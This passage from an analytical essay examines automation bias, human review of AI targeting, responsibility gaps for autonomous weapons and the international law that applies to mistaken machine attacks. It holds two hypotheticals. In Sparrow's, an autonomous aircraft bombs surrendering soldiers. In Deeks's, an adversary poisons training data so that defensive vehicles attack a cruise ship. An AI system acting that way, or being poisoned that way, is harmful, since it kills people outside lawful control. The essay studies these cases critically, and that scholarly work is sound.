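| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the third row are the most useful because they exclude rounds where the advice was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. By that measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled by the machine's advice. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap, running from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched public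 made almost no distinction.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. They cover 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as all their easier rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been correct in about half of those rounds, or 258, but the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. That would mean cadets rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

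The study also cannot show that military training made the difference. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think training is a likely cause. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a little course credit. The cadets were also much better than the public at recognising the aircraft. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and several other differences, but the data include only 20 cadet errors.

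### How far a survey resembles command

The task imitates one part of a junior operator's job fairly well. Horowitz and Kahn point out that low-ranking personnel identify aircraft with the help of decision aids, and say they have no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The time limits are also realistic, and longer than a ship would have to defend itself against a missile a few seconds away.

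A survey cannot reproduce the fear or noise of combat, and no respondent was fighting gunboats at the same time. Respondents worked alone, so nobody could give them a wrong altitude. In the easier rounds they could find the answer by comparing the picture with a printed guide, whereas Rogers could not see the aircraft. It is hard to say in which direction these differences affect the results, because danger might make an officer check more carefully or leave no time to check.

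The machine's error rate is a clearer problem, because the survey's adviser was wrong about half the time and no army would knowingly field such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen a system give the right answer 500 times has less reason to check the next one. The experiments may therefore understate the danger from accurate systems.

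They also test only one kind of automation bias, in which a person follows bad advice, and could not test the other, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Nor do they examine the organisation's influence on its operators. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's procedures tell operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the commanders who wrote the procedures. The findings on the Patriot crew's training fit that description.

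The decisions tested in these experiments are very different from a head of government's, which depends on the enemy's intentions as well as on whether a warning is true. The experiments provide important evidence about the people who supply a president's information, but they cannot show how well a president would use it.

### Judgement as a resource that runs out

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) recounts leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

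Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them, because close combat demands a kind of judgement that computers lack. His own story fits this conclusion poorly, since the judgement that failed was entirely human. He accepts that software flagging contradictions between the reports might have helped. He does not say that exhaustion caused the mistake, but it could easily have contributed after twenty hours of fighting and climbing.

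The philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a person has a limited capacity for judgement in a given period. Fatigue, stress and overload deplete it, and rest restores it. A decision that would exhaust a novice may tire a veteran only a little. When this capacity runs low, people overlook information and make dangerous choices, so they should take on less or stop altogether, and a nap is "sometimes the operationally sound decision".

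They apply the idea to opaque systems, meaning software whose users cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. By default, a commander should not use such a system, and should consider it only if working without it would use up the judgement needed for present tasks and leave too little for the next ones. Even then, simpler software or a subordinate with time to spare would be better.

Wood and Rebera imagine a commander who can handle the current threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might let software sort her intelligence reports, or let it launch interceptors when certain triggers are met. She could also hand it the full targeting process, but only against incoming missiles and drones. Each choice leaves her more judgement for the decisions she keeps, although she must use some of it immediately to set the software's limits.

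The idea that judgement is a reserve that runs down is a conceptual argument, and nobody can measure how much a person has left. Psychologists once made a similar claim about willpower, but a 2016 replication across more than 20 laboratories found almost no effect. The practical advice to limit hours and workload does not depend on such a reserve, because long hours without sleep impair attention and a person can watch only a limited number of things at once.

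Commanders must assess their own state when they are least able to do so. Wood and Rebera rely on honesty, self-knowledge and the courage to admit one's limits. They accept that institutional rules can check a commander's intuitions, but they put more weight on character than seems safe after twenty hours of fighting. An army should also set external limits, for example by fixing the length of a watch or requiring a rested officer to confirm certain decisions.

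Delegating tasks preserves judgement only if someone still has the capacity to check the results. Captain Rogers had sensibly made his most experienced air-defence officer responsible for the air picture so that he himself could concentrate on the gunboats. But that officer was overloaded too, because he also had to report to headquarters by radio, and the inquiry found that this reduced his ability to assess the aircraft for himself.

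### Reviewing a thousand targets a day

Overload is also the usual worry about target lists produced with AI. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the pace reported for the start of the 2026 American campaign against Iran. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer would have about 86 seconds for each target. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have about 29 minutes each:

time per target = number of reviewers × 24 hours ÷ number of targets

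Target reviews in a fast campaign were not necessarily superficial, because staff may have examined many of the targets weeks earlier. In that case, their task on the day would be to check whether anything had changed, such as whether a barracks was now a clinic.

Allowing 29 minutes per target requires 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, which means at least 40 people on 12-hour shifts. With a total staff of 20, only ten are working at any time, and each target gets about 14 minutes. If an analyst, a lawyer and an intelligence officer must each examine every target, those minutes have to cover all three reviews. If one commander must personally approve every strike, that commander has only 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

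Kahn and colleagues report that the American 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000, using software called the Maven Smart System. At 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people could give each target 48 hours of combined work, while 20 people could give it 29 minutes. Much of the lost time was probably clerical work that people no longer need to do. But some of those 2,000 people may have noticed mistakes while doing it, and a force that cuts its staff this far should find out how many did.

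The alleged problem with Israel's Lavender system was that people checked each name too quickly. Anonymous sources told +972 and Local Call that the checks took 20 seconds, that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 names in under six hours. At the slower pace of 29 minutes each, a team of 20 working round the clock could have reviewed the whole list in 37 days. The war lasted two years, so if the sources are right, the army had time for far longer checks.

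The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack was lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. They attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

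These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A rule can require an independent examination that a hurried officer doesn't carry out, and the officer has less to check if a commander accepts low confidence. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name, what evidence they opened and how many names they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published them.

### When human review catches errors

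Reviewers need evidence that would look different if the machine were wrong. NORAD's officers had such evidence in the raw sensor reports, and Petrov got it when the radars stayed blank. Neither the Patriot crew's transponder query nor the reported check that a person marked by Lavender was male could provide it. Before fielding a system, a commander can list its most likely errors and ask what a reviewer would see in each case, because adding a reviewer will not help if a false alarm would look exactly like a true one.

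The reviewer also needs enough spare attention to check the data. Several consoles on the Vincennes showed the correct altitude, and more time might only have led to more shouting. It would have helped to assign one person only to test the identification. An officer told the captain that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nobody had the job of finding out. The person with that job should read the original data before hearing what everyone else thinks, because several people repeating one report can be mistaken for independent sources.

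Training should include false alarms as well as attacks, because people who have never seen a system fail will find it hard to recognise a failure. The Patriot crew had little practice with false alarms. The cadets, who were better at the task and better informed about AI, were harder to mislead, but the experiments can't show which advantage mattered more.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to say no without unacceptable danger or penalty. This is hardest when a missile may be seconds away, and training could not have removed the danger the Patriot crew would have faced by waiting. A force can reduce that danger by having another battery cover the first, or by setting stricter criteria for what counts as a threat. Waiting usually does much less harm when the reviewer is checking a target list. The staff can put a doubtful name aside until the next day, and a commander who wants them to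 do so can stop counting the delay against their output.

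## Whether delegation to machines leaves no one responsible

It would be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing an error that nothing on the screen could have exposed. Some philosophers think that when a machine is autonomous enough, it would be just as unfair to blame anyone else. They call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one fairly can be. Their claim is about moral responsibility, and a court might reach a different answer about legal responsibility.

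### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and a person who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is. Responsibility depends on control, which for Matthias requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.

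Machines that learn upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered on Mars. Better programming cannot remove every such error, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias did not want to give up such machines, and thought that moral practice and the law would have to adapt.

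Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war and reached a stricter conclusion. His example is an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft's software has registered the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow cannot find anyone who could fairly face one here. Together, he and Matthias supply this argument:

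1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. People are responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
3. Designers and commanders can neither control nor foresee what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will do.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths it causes, and using it is unjust.

Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this point. He compared them to long-range artillery, whose users accept that some shells will land off target. His argument concerns weapons that choose their own targets and revise their own goals, so it applies to real systems only as far as they resemble such weapons.

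### Whether every death needs someone to answer for it

Sparrow thinks respect for an enemy requires someone to take responsibility for killing them. Otherwise, he argues, they are treated like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Prosecutors also cannot deter war crimes if they can never identify a criminal. He makes an exception for accidents, and considers a weapon unacceptable only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for its victims. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

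John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, has argued that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. A machine can make the choice without suffering for it. On this view, leaving no one responsible is sometimes worthwhile because it spares people a burden that does nobody any good.

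His argument suits the hospital much better than a war. The doctors did not choose to have only one ventilator, and the patients belong to the community that wrote the rules. A government that automates retaliation chooses to endanger foreigners who had no say, and if it expects no blame for mistakes, it has less reason to avoid them. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, warns that layers of computation and procedure can become "a kind of moral car wash" that leads leaders to see violence as technically authorised and no longer as their own act.

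Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, is hesitant to call responsibility gaps a problem as such. Animals also cause harms for which a person would be responsible had a person caused them, and few people find that morally scandalous in itself. But wild animals, unlike weapons, act without anyone deploying them. The requirement seems right in a modest form: a government should not adopt a way of killing that regularly leaves nobody to answer to the victims.

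### The commander who knowingly runs a risk

Himmelreich mainly disputes the claim that commanders lack control. He grants that responsibility requires control, and defines control strictly. A commander controls an outcome if it would happen in every relevantly similar situation where the commander gave a certain order, and in none where the commander did not give it.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. By this definition, the commander controls whether the drone might bomb somebody, since without the order it would have stayed on the ground. The commander does not control whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in a slightly different situation it might have bombed another column or none. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would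 excuse the killer for having no control over which captive dies.

Unlike the killer, who meant to kill, a commander may mean well. Himmelreich therefore adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The leader may have done nothing wrong, but still has to justify the decision and perhaps apologise to the families. Himmelreich calls such a person *answerable*, meaning that others can fairly demand reasons from that person. Calling the leader *blameworthy* is a harsher judgement, which depends on whether the leader ignored evidence or took a reckless risk.

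The distinction helps answer an objection that Matthias raised in a footnote. Knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, he wrote, is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle responsibility. A failure rate cannot explain why one particular lift stuck. But a person who puts a machine into service knowing its failure rate has accepted that some failures will happen, and it is fair to ask them why that was worth it.

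Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that if an autonomous weapon were merely unpredictable, its commander would be as responsible for it as an artillery officer is for stray shells. But he thought a weapon that really chose its targets would be different, because orders would influence its behaviour without determining it. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to be fully responsible for what they choose to do.

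That comparison weakens his argument. When adults arm children, most people blame the adults more because the children cannot understand what they are doing. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys a weapon that cannot understand what it is doing would bear more responsibility.

Sparrow holds that an autonomous agent acts on its own ends, and that nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Schieman objects in *The Soldier's Share* that by this standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. Schieman's example of shared responsibility in war is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her family. The army had waived Green's criminal record to enlist him. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. His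 guilt does not reduce the fault of the officers who left him on duty. If a machine had done the killing, there would be no guilty soldier, but the officers would still be at fault.

Responsibility requires the means to know about a risk as well as control over it, and a commander might have only control. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) holds leaders responsible if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway. A commander who cannot predict what a system will do can usually find out that it is unpredictable, and its unpredictability is a good reason to keep it away from anything it could destroy by mistake.

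Sparrow later acknowledged in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the strongest argument from respect requires people to regard the robot as the killer. If the robot is only its commander's means of killing, the argument rests on conventions about what respect demands. He still thought those conventions strong enough to justify a ban.

### Why the machine cannot take the blame

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that the machine is not responsible. Sparrow argues that anyone responsible for an act is a fit subject for punishment, and that punishment requires suffering that others find morally compelling. An army could cut a robot's power or melt it down, but a victim's family would have no reason to feel that justice had been done. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

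The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The argument's focus on punishment is a weakness, since punishment is only one reason to look for a responsible person. Victims' families may also want an explanation, an apology or a promise that the harm will not happen again, and a commander can owe them all of these without deserving punishment.

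Leaders may still be tempted to treat the machine as responsible. Erskine and Miller worry that language models imitate deliberation so well that users will think them capable of moral judgement, which would let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". A minister who says "the system decided" to attack is still responsible, because the minister approved letting the system decide.

### Many people, or the state itself

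Those who argue that there is a responsibility gap rule out each candidate separately and conclude that nobody is responsible. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, objects that an army's chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. If a weapon operates within that chain, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can all be responsible for what it does. Miller likewise thinks that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger share responsibility with the leaders in charge.

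Several people can each be fully to blame for the same killing, as when two men push a third off a cliff. One worry is that 500 people involved in a massacre will still each feel responsible for only a five-hundredth of it. Schieman finds it more frightening that many people could be to blame for a machine's killings than that nobody could be.

Responsibility can be shared only if somebody has it. Suppose nobody tested a sensor in fog, because the air force assumed that the manufacturer had done so and the manufacturer assumed that the air force would. If both assumptions were reasonable, nobody in either organisation did anything blameworthy.

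Toni Erskine argues that states and other formal organisations can themselves be moral agents. They have procedures for reaching decisions, they can examine and revise their aims, and they keep their identity when their members change. A state can therefore be responsible for leaving the fog test to chance even if each official acted reasonably, and it remains responsible after the leader who bought the sensor has retired.

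Sparrow's objection to blaming a robot, that it cannot suffer, seems to apply to a state too. But a state can give its reasons, pay compensation and change its rules, and it does so through people who are capable of remorse. The more serious difficulty is that taxpayers who had no part in the decision will pay the compensation, while the officials who were at fault may use the institution to avoid blame. The state should be held responsible in addition to those officials, and an inquiry that concludes only that "the system failed" has stopped too early if somebody designed that system badly.

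### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who could not have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

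The fear of a gap may make it more likely that operators are blamed unfairly. Himmelreich cites Danaher's earlier idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish a wrongdoer and cannot find one. The operator is easy to find, because the duty roster shows who was at the controls. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) describes responsibility for military robots as the outcome of continuing negotiations among the people involved. A lieutenant has little bargaining power against a general and a defence contractor. Filler also warns that operators may take the blame without having had any practical ability to intervene, while senior leaders plead that they knew too little.

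Navies hold captains responsible for work they delegate. As Filler explains, an American captain who was asleep when her ship negligently hit another vessel can still lose her command, because she was responsible for having a crew that could sail safely without her. This rule gives captains a strong reason to train their crews. It is a condition of holding the office, and it would be cruel if people took it as proof of personal wickedness.

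However, an operator who had clear evidence of a mistake and enough time to act on it cannot escape blame by calling the job a crumple zone. Whether an operator is to blame depends on what a competent person could have done with the same information, training and time.

### A standing order and a false alarm

Suppose a head of government signs a standing order for automatic retaliation. If the warning system reports at least five missiles approaching the country's bases, it will launch conventional missiles at the enemy's airfields unless a duty officer cancels within 40 seconds. A general chose the threshold of five and how confident the software must be to count an object as a missile. The designer who trained the software told the general that tests suggested a 1 per cent chance each year of a false alarm that would meet the order's conditions, and the general told the leader.

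One night an old satellite breaks up as it falls through the atmosphere, and the software classifies six of the pieces as missiles. The officer sees six tracks, the word "attack" and a countdown. The officer has no second sensor to consult and no time to phone anyone. The officer lets the countdown finish, the missiles launched in response kill 200 people, and a war begins.

Sparrow's argument barely applies to this case, because the machine formed no aims of its own and did exactly what the order required. Matthias might rightly point out that nobody wrote the learned rule that confused debris with missiles. But people chose to connect that rule to a missile battery, and they knew it would sometimes be wrong.

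The leader is answerable for the deaths, because the launch required the leader's signature and the leader knew of the 1 per cent risk. Whether the leader is also to blame depends on why the order seemed necessary. If enough launchers would have survived a real attack, the country could have waited to see whether anything exploded, and it was reckless to risk an accidental war to save a few minutes. If an attack would have left the country defenceless, the leader was more like the head of the rescue team, who made a dangerous decision for a serious reason. Refusing to sign would also have led to deaths if a real attack had come. Filler points out that commanders who reject a useful system can also be responsible for harm they might have avoided.

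A leader who inherited the order would have only a slightly better excuse than the one who gave it. Kennedy did not write Eisenhower's instructions, but once an aide warned him of the danger, leaving them in force was his own decision. A new leader deserves some time to find out what predecessors have signed, but a full term is too long.

The general is responsible for the details. Requiring radar confirmation or setting the threshold at 20 missiles might have stopped the launch. If the general considered these options and rejected them for good military reasons, the leader should have heard those reasons. If the general picked a threshold of five because it made the force look ready in exercises, the general deserves much of the blame. It was also the general's job to ask what the officer would see during a false alarm, which would have been the same screen as during a real attack.

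Philosophers disagree most about a designer like this one. Sparrow thinks that makers who disclose a weapon's weakness pass responsibility to the people who use it anyway. Miller holds designers who knew of the danger partly responsible for the result. Sparrow's view is fairer to a designer who reports a failure rate and reasonably expects the general to act on it. Miller's fits better if she knew that the general would ignore the figure, since she could have refused to connect the software to the launchers. If she had never tested the software against falling debris, a test that any specialist in tracking satellites would have suggested, the 1 per cent figure was itself misleading and she would deserve much of the blame.

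The officer had the most direct control of the four. On Himmelreich's definition, the leader controlled only a risk, whereas the officer controlled this launch, because pressing the button would have stopped it. Investigators who considered only who could have prevented the deaths would therefore start with the officer, who is the least to blame. Himmelreich does not claim that control alone makes a person responsible, and the officer's case shows why it cannot. The officer could have stopped the launch but had no way to discover that it should be stopped, so blaming the officer would create a moral crumple zone.

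### Changing the time and the error rate

If the countdown lasted two seconds instead of 40, the officer would bear almost no responsibility, because nobody could read the screen in that time. The leader and the general would be as responsible as before. They would also have misled the public if they had said that a human could always stop a launch.

With ten minutes, the officer could call the satellite-tracking centre, learn that debris was due that night, and cancel the launch. An officer who had the number and did not call would be seriously at fault. That would not reduce the leader's responsibility, because the leader's order would still have allowed a launch without anyone's approval. If the officer reached the leader and the leader let the countdown run, the leader would be responsible for the launch as well as the order.

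It also matters whether the 40-second limit was imposed or chosen. If the general chose it because quick responses scored well in exercises, the general is responsible for the officer's inability to check.

The error rate mainly changes the judgement of the leader, but it affects the officer too. Suppose that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year and that the system would detect it. The proportion of alarms that are false then depends heavily on how often the software makes this kind of mistake:

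| Chance of a false alarm each year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Share of all alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |

At 10 per cent, the leader has signed an order that will probably start a war by mistake within the decade, which is hard to excuse. At 1 per cent, ten alarms in 11 are false. An officer who knew this would have good reason to cancel even without further evidence, unless failing to retaliate would be more than ten times as bad as attacking by mistake. The officer would then bear some blame for letting the countdown run. But if the general had trained the officer to trust the system and kept the figures secret, that blame would move to the general.

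Real officers could not do this calculation with any confidence, because nobody knows the true chance of an attack. The rate of false alarms might also be unknown. That would not excuse the leader, who could have refused to sign until someone had measured the rate. If the designer had concealed bad test results, most of the blame would be hers, but the leader would still have to explain why nobody else had checked the results.

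A real gap in responsibility is most plausible at 0.01 per cent. Suppose that independent experts tested the system thoroughly, the country had no safer way to deter an attack, and the officer was right to trust an alarm that was very probably true. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame for the 200 deaths. The leader must still explain the decision to the families, and the state still owes them an apology and compensation. Sparrow's exception for accidents would cover this case, as long as such cases stayed rare.

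The gap in responsibility would look wider if the software kept learning after the leader signed. Suppose it was accurate at first but gradually came to classify falling debris as an attack. The leader could not have predicted that particular change, but knew the software would change and could have ordered the general to disconnect the launchers after every update until someone had tested the new version.

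## Who answers in law

The families of the 200 people killed in that mistaken launch might want to sue the government that fired the missiles, have its leader prosecuted, or sue the company that wrote the software. These would be different kinds of case in different courts, and moral blame would not decide any of them. A court needs a rule that binds the defendant, proof of whatever state of mind the rule requires, and jurisdiction to hear the case.

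### The state

A state is responsible under international law when it breaches an obligation through conduct attributed to it, meaning conduct that counts as its own. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission completed rules, widely accepted as customary law, that attribute to a state whatever its armed forces do, even if soldiers exceed their orders. The rules also attribute to a state the acts of private people whom it instructs, directs or controls.

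A missile battery has no legal standing, so its launches are acts of the forces that switched it on. A government therefore can't escape responsibility by arguing that its software exceeded its instructions. Attribution to the government is less certain when private companies hack foreign criminals under Trump's August memorandum, because approving an operation is not quite the same as directing it.

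It is harder to say whether a mistaken attack breaches the UN Charter. A state may use force in self-defence, but the Charter does not specify how careful the state must be in deciding that it is under attack. Ashley Deeks, one of the lawyers who predicted in 2018 that governments would use machine learning in such decisions, has since examined three ways in which a defensive system might wrongly use force. All three involve armed underwater vehicles that a state leaves at sea indefinitely.

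- **A flawed system.** Two of State B's warships pass peacefully through State A's coastal waters, as international law allows. The vehicles mistake this for an imminent attack and sink them. The training data may have been poor or the vehicles too sensitive to threats, and the engineers may never find out which.
- **A poisoned system.** State B corrupts the data on which State A trains its vehicles. They mistake a cruise ship from State C, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack, and fire at it and at a naval operations centre in State C.
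- **Competing systems.** State A's vehicles approach State B's and probe them with sonar. State B's vehicles jam the sonar, State A's treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and State B's sink them. Each side's vehicles behaved as their makers had trained them to.

Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must believe in good faith that it faces an attack, and that this belief must be objectively reasonable, meaning that a careful state with the same information would share it. She has little state practice to draw on. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible for a mistake of fact, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan and several others seemed to agree.

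When a machine makes the mistake, a court would have to judge reasonable care mainly by what the state did before deployment. Deeks expects a reasonable state to train the system on enough good data, test it under realistic conditions, make sure it uses only necessary and proportionate force, and have lawyers review the weapon. Because the technology is new and the stakes are high, she would add three checks: very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against a rival AI system. If governments think these checks go beyond what is reasonable, she proposes that they adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that includes them.

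Under the basic standard, State A might not have acted unlawfully when its flawed vehicles sank the warships, but it would have to prove it had been careful. Deeks thinks the extra checks should have caught the fault. For the poisoned system, responsibility depends on when State B interfered. If State B corrupted the data before State A's weapons review, State A is probably responsible, because reasonable security and testing would have exposed the problem. If State B broke in later, past reasonable defences, State A could plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control. Others might object that anyone who fields such a system accepts that risk.

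State B would have unlawfully interfered in State A's affairs, and it might also have breached the ban on force if it could have foreseen the missiles. Deeks thinks both states were unreasonable not to expect an encounter between the competing systems. Such an encounter might have counted as force majeure in 2015, when it would have been rare, but not now.

An alternative is strict liability, which would make a state responsible for any mistaken attack, however careful it had been. The wording of the Charter gives this some support, since it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" rather than whenever a state reasonably believes one has. In 2003 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". Strict liability also seems fairer to State B's sailors, who had no say in State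 A's decision to take the risk. And the evidence of State A's care would be in its own classified files, so making State A prove its case would help only if it disclosed them.

The excuse of reasonable mistake is also hard to apply to machines. Marko Milanovic, a lawyer who has studied the question closely, tentatively limits the excuse to on-the-spot reactions that leave no time for deliberation. The Vincennes's captain had a few minutes to decide, but a government that leaves armed vehicles at sea for years has had plenty of time to consider whether they should fire on their own.

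However, strict liability would give states a reason not to admit a technical failure just when admitting it might prevent a war. Deeks says that State A would need to contact State C immediately after the poisoned vehicles fired, and possibly share forensic records, to show State C that it had no need to fire back. A government may be less willing to do this if it would also be admitting to an illegal war. The best solution is probably not to find that a careful state broke the law, but still to make it pay for the damage. The 2001 rules leave open whether a state with a valid excuse still owes compensation, and lawyers disagree about whether it would in this case.

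### The individual's state of mind

Criminal courts require proof of what a person intended or knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" by default. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, notes that for knowledge of a future event, the court's appeal judges require virtual certainty that it will occur.

Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, writes that if an algorithm, or a person relying on one, carries out an unlawful attack, there may be no human with a guilty mind. The Asser Institute's *New publication Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack military targets, such as tanks, that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. The programmer and the commander both intended it to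 hit tanks, and the operator did not choose the bus as a target.

Suppose the commander had read a test report saying that one attack in 100 would hit a civilian vehicle. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance of hitting at least one is more than 99.99 per cent, but in any single attack it is only 1 per cent, far short of virtual certainty. A prosecutor who charges the attack on one bus would probably fail, even though the commander knew that the campaign would hit some civilian vehicles. Charging the campaign as a whole might work better, but judges would have to accept that knowing an error rate amounts to knowing the result.

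Conviction would be easier if the law required only recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians, and according to the Red Cross commentary, that word includes recklessness. The Rome Statute uses the word "intentionally", and lawyers disagree about whether that also covers people who knowingly accept a risk of killing civilians.

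Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, doesn't think the broader reading would solve the problem. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she finds that most cases where people work with autonomous systems would not meet even the lower standard, because autonomy changes the conditions in which they think and decide. An operator who has seen a system correctly identify 500 tanks may not consider the risk to buses. The broader reading is more useful against a commander who read the test report and still sent the weapon to a busy road.

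Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, thinks the problem is overstated. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to him, his objection rests on a comparison with human mistakes. People also kill civilians without intending to, and nobody went to prison for shooting down the Iranian airliner. Heller is right that honest mistakes went unpunished long before autonomous weapons, but software that repeats a mistake may make a prosecutor's job easier. Spadaro points out that the first malfunction may not be a crime, but it puts the operator and the superior on notice. If they use the weapon again without fixing it, they will find it harder to claim ignorance.

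An operator might also do nothing after seeing the weapon turn towards the bus. Bo has asked whether failing to stop the weapon would be a war crime. The Rome Statute has no general rule on crimes of omission, so the answer is unsettled. The case would be strongest against an operator who recognised the bus and had time to abort the attack.

### The crime of aggression

The missiles in the standing-order case were aimed at the enemy's airfields, which are lawful targets in a war. The launch might therefore involve no war crime, even though it started a war illegally. The closest crime is aggression, which means planning, preparing, initiating or executing a use of force that manifestly violates the Charter. It applies only to people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action. The leader would qualify, and perhaps the general, but not the duty officer or the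 designer.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the attack illegal. A leader who believed the false alarm thought the country was defending itself. One who signed the order months earlier, and was asleep during the launch, knew only that there was some risk of attacking by mistake. Signing it may well have been reckless, but it is doubtful that recklessness is enough to convict.

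The International Criminal Court also cannot try nationals of non-member states for aggression unless the UN Security Council refers the case. The United States, Russia and China are not members, and each can veto a referral. The leaders most likely to automate strategic decisions are therefore very unlikely to be tried for aggression.

### Superiors and the machine as subordinate

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. In 1945 an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on this basis for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

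1. The defendant had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
2. The subordinates committed a crime, or were about to, as a result of the defendant's failure to control them properly.
3. The defendant, if a military commander, knew or should have known of it. A civilian superior must have known, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.
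4. The defendant failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crime or refer it to the authorities.

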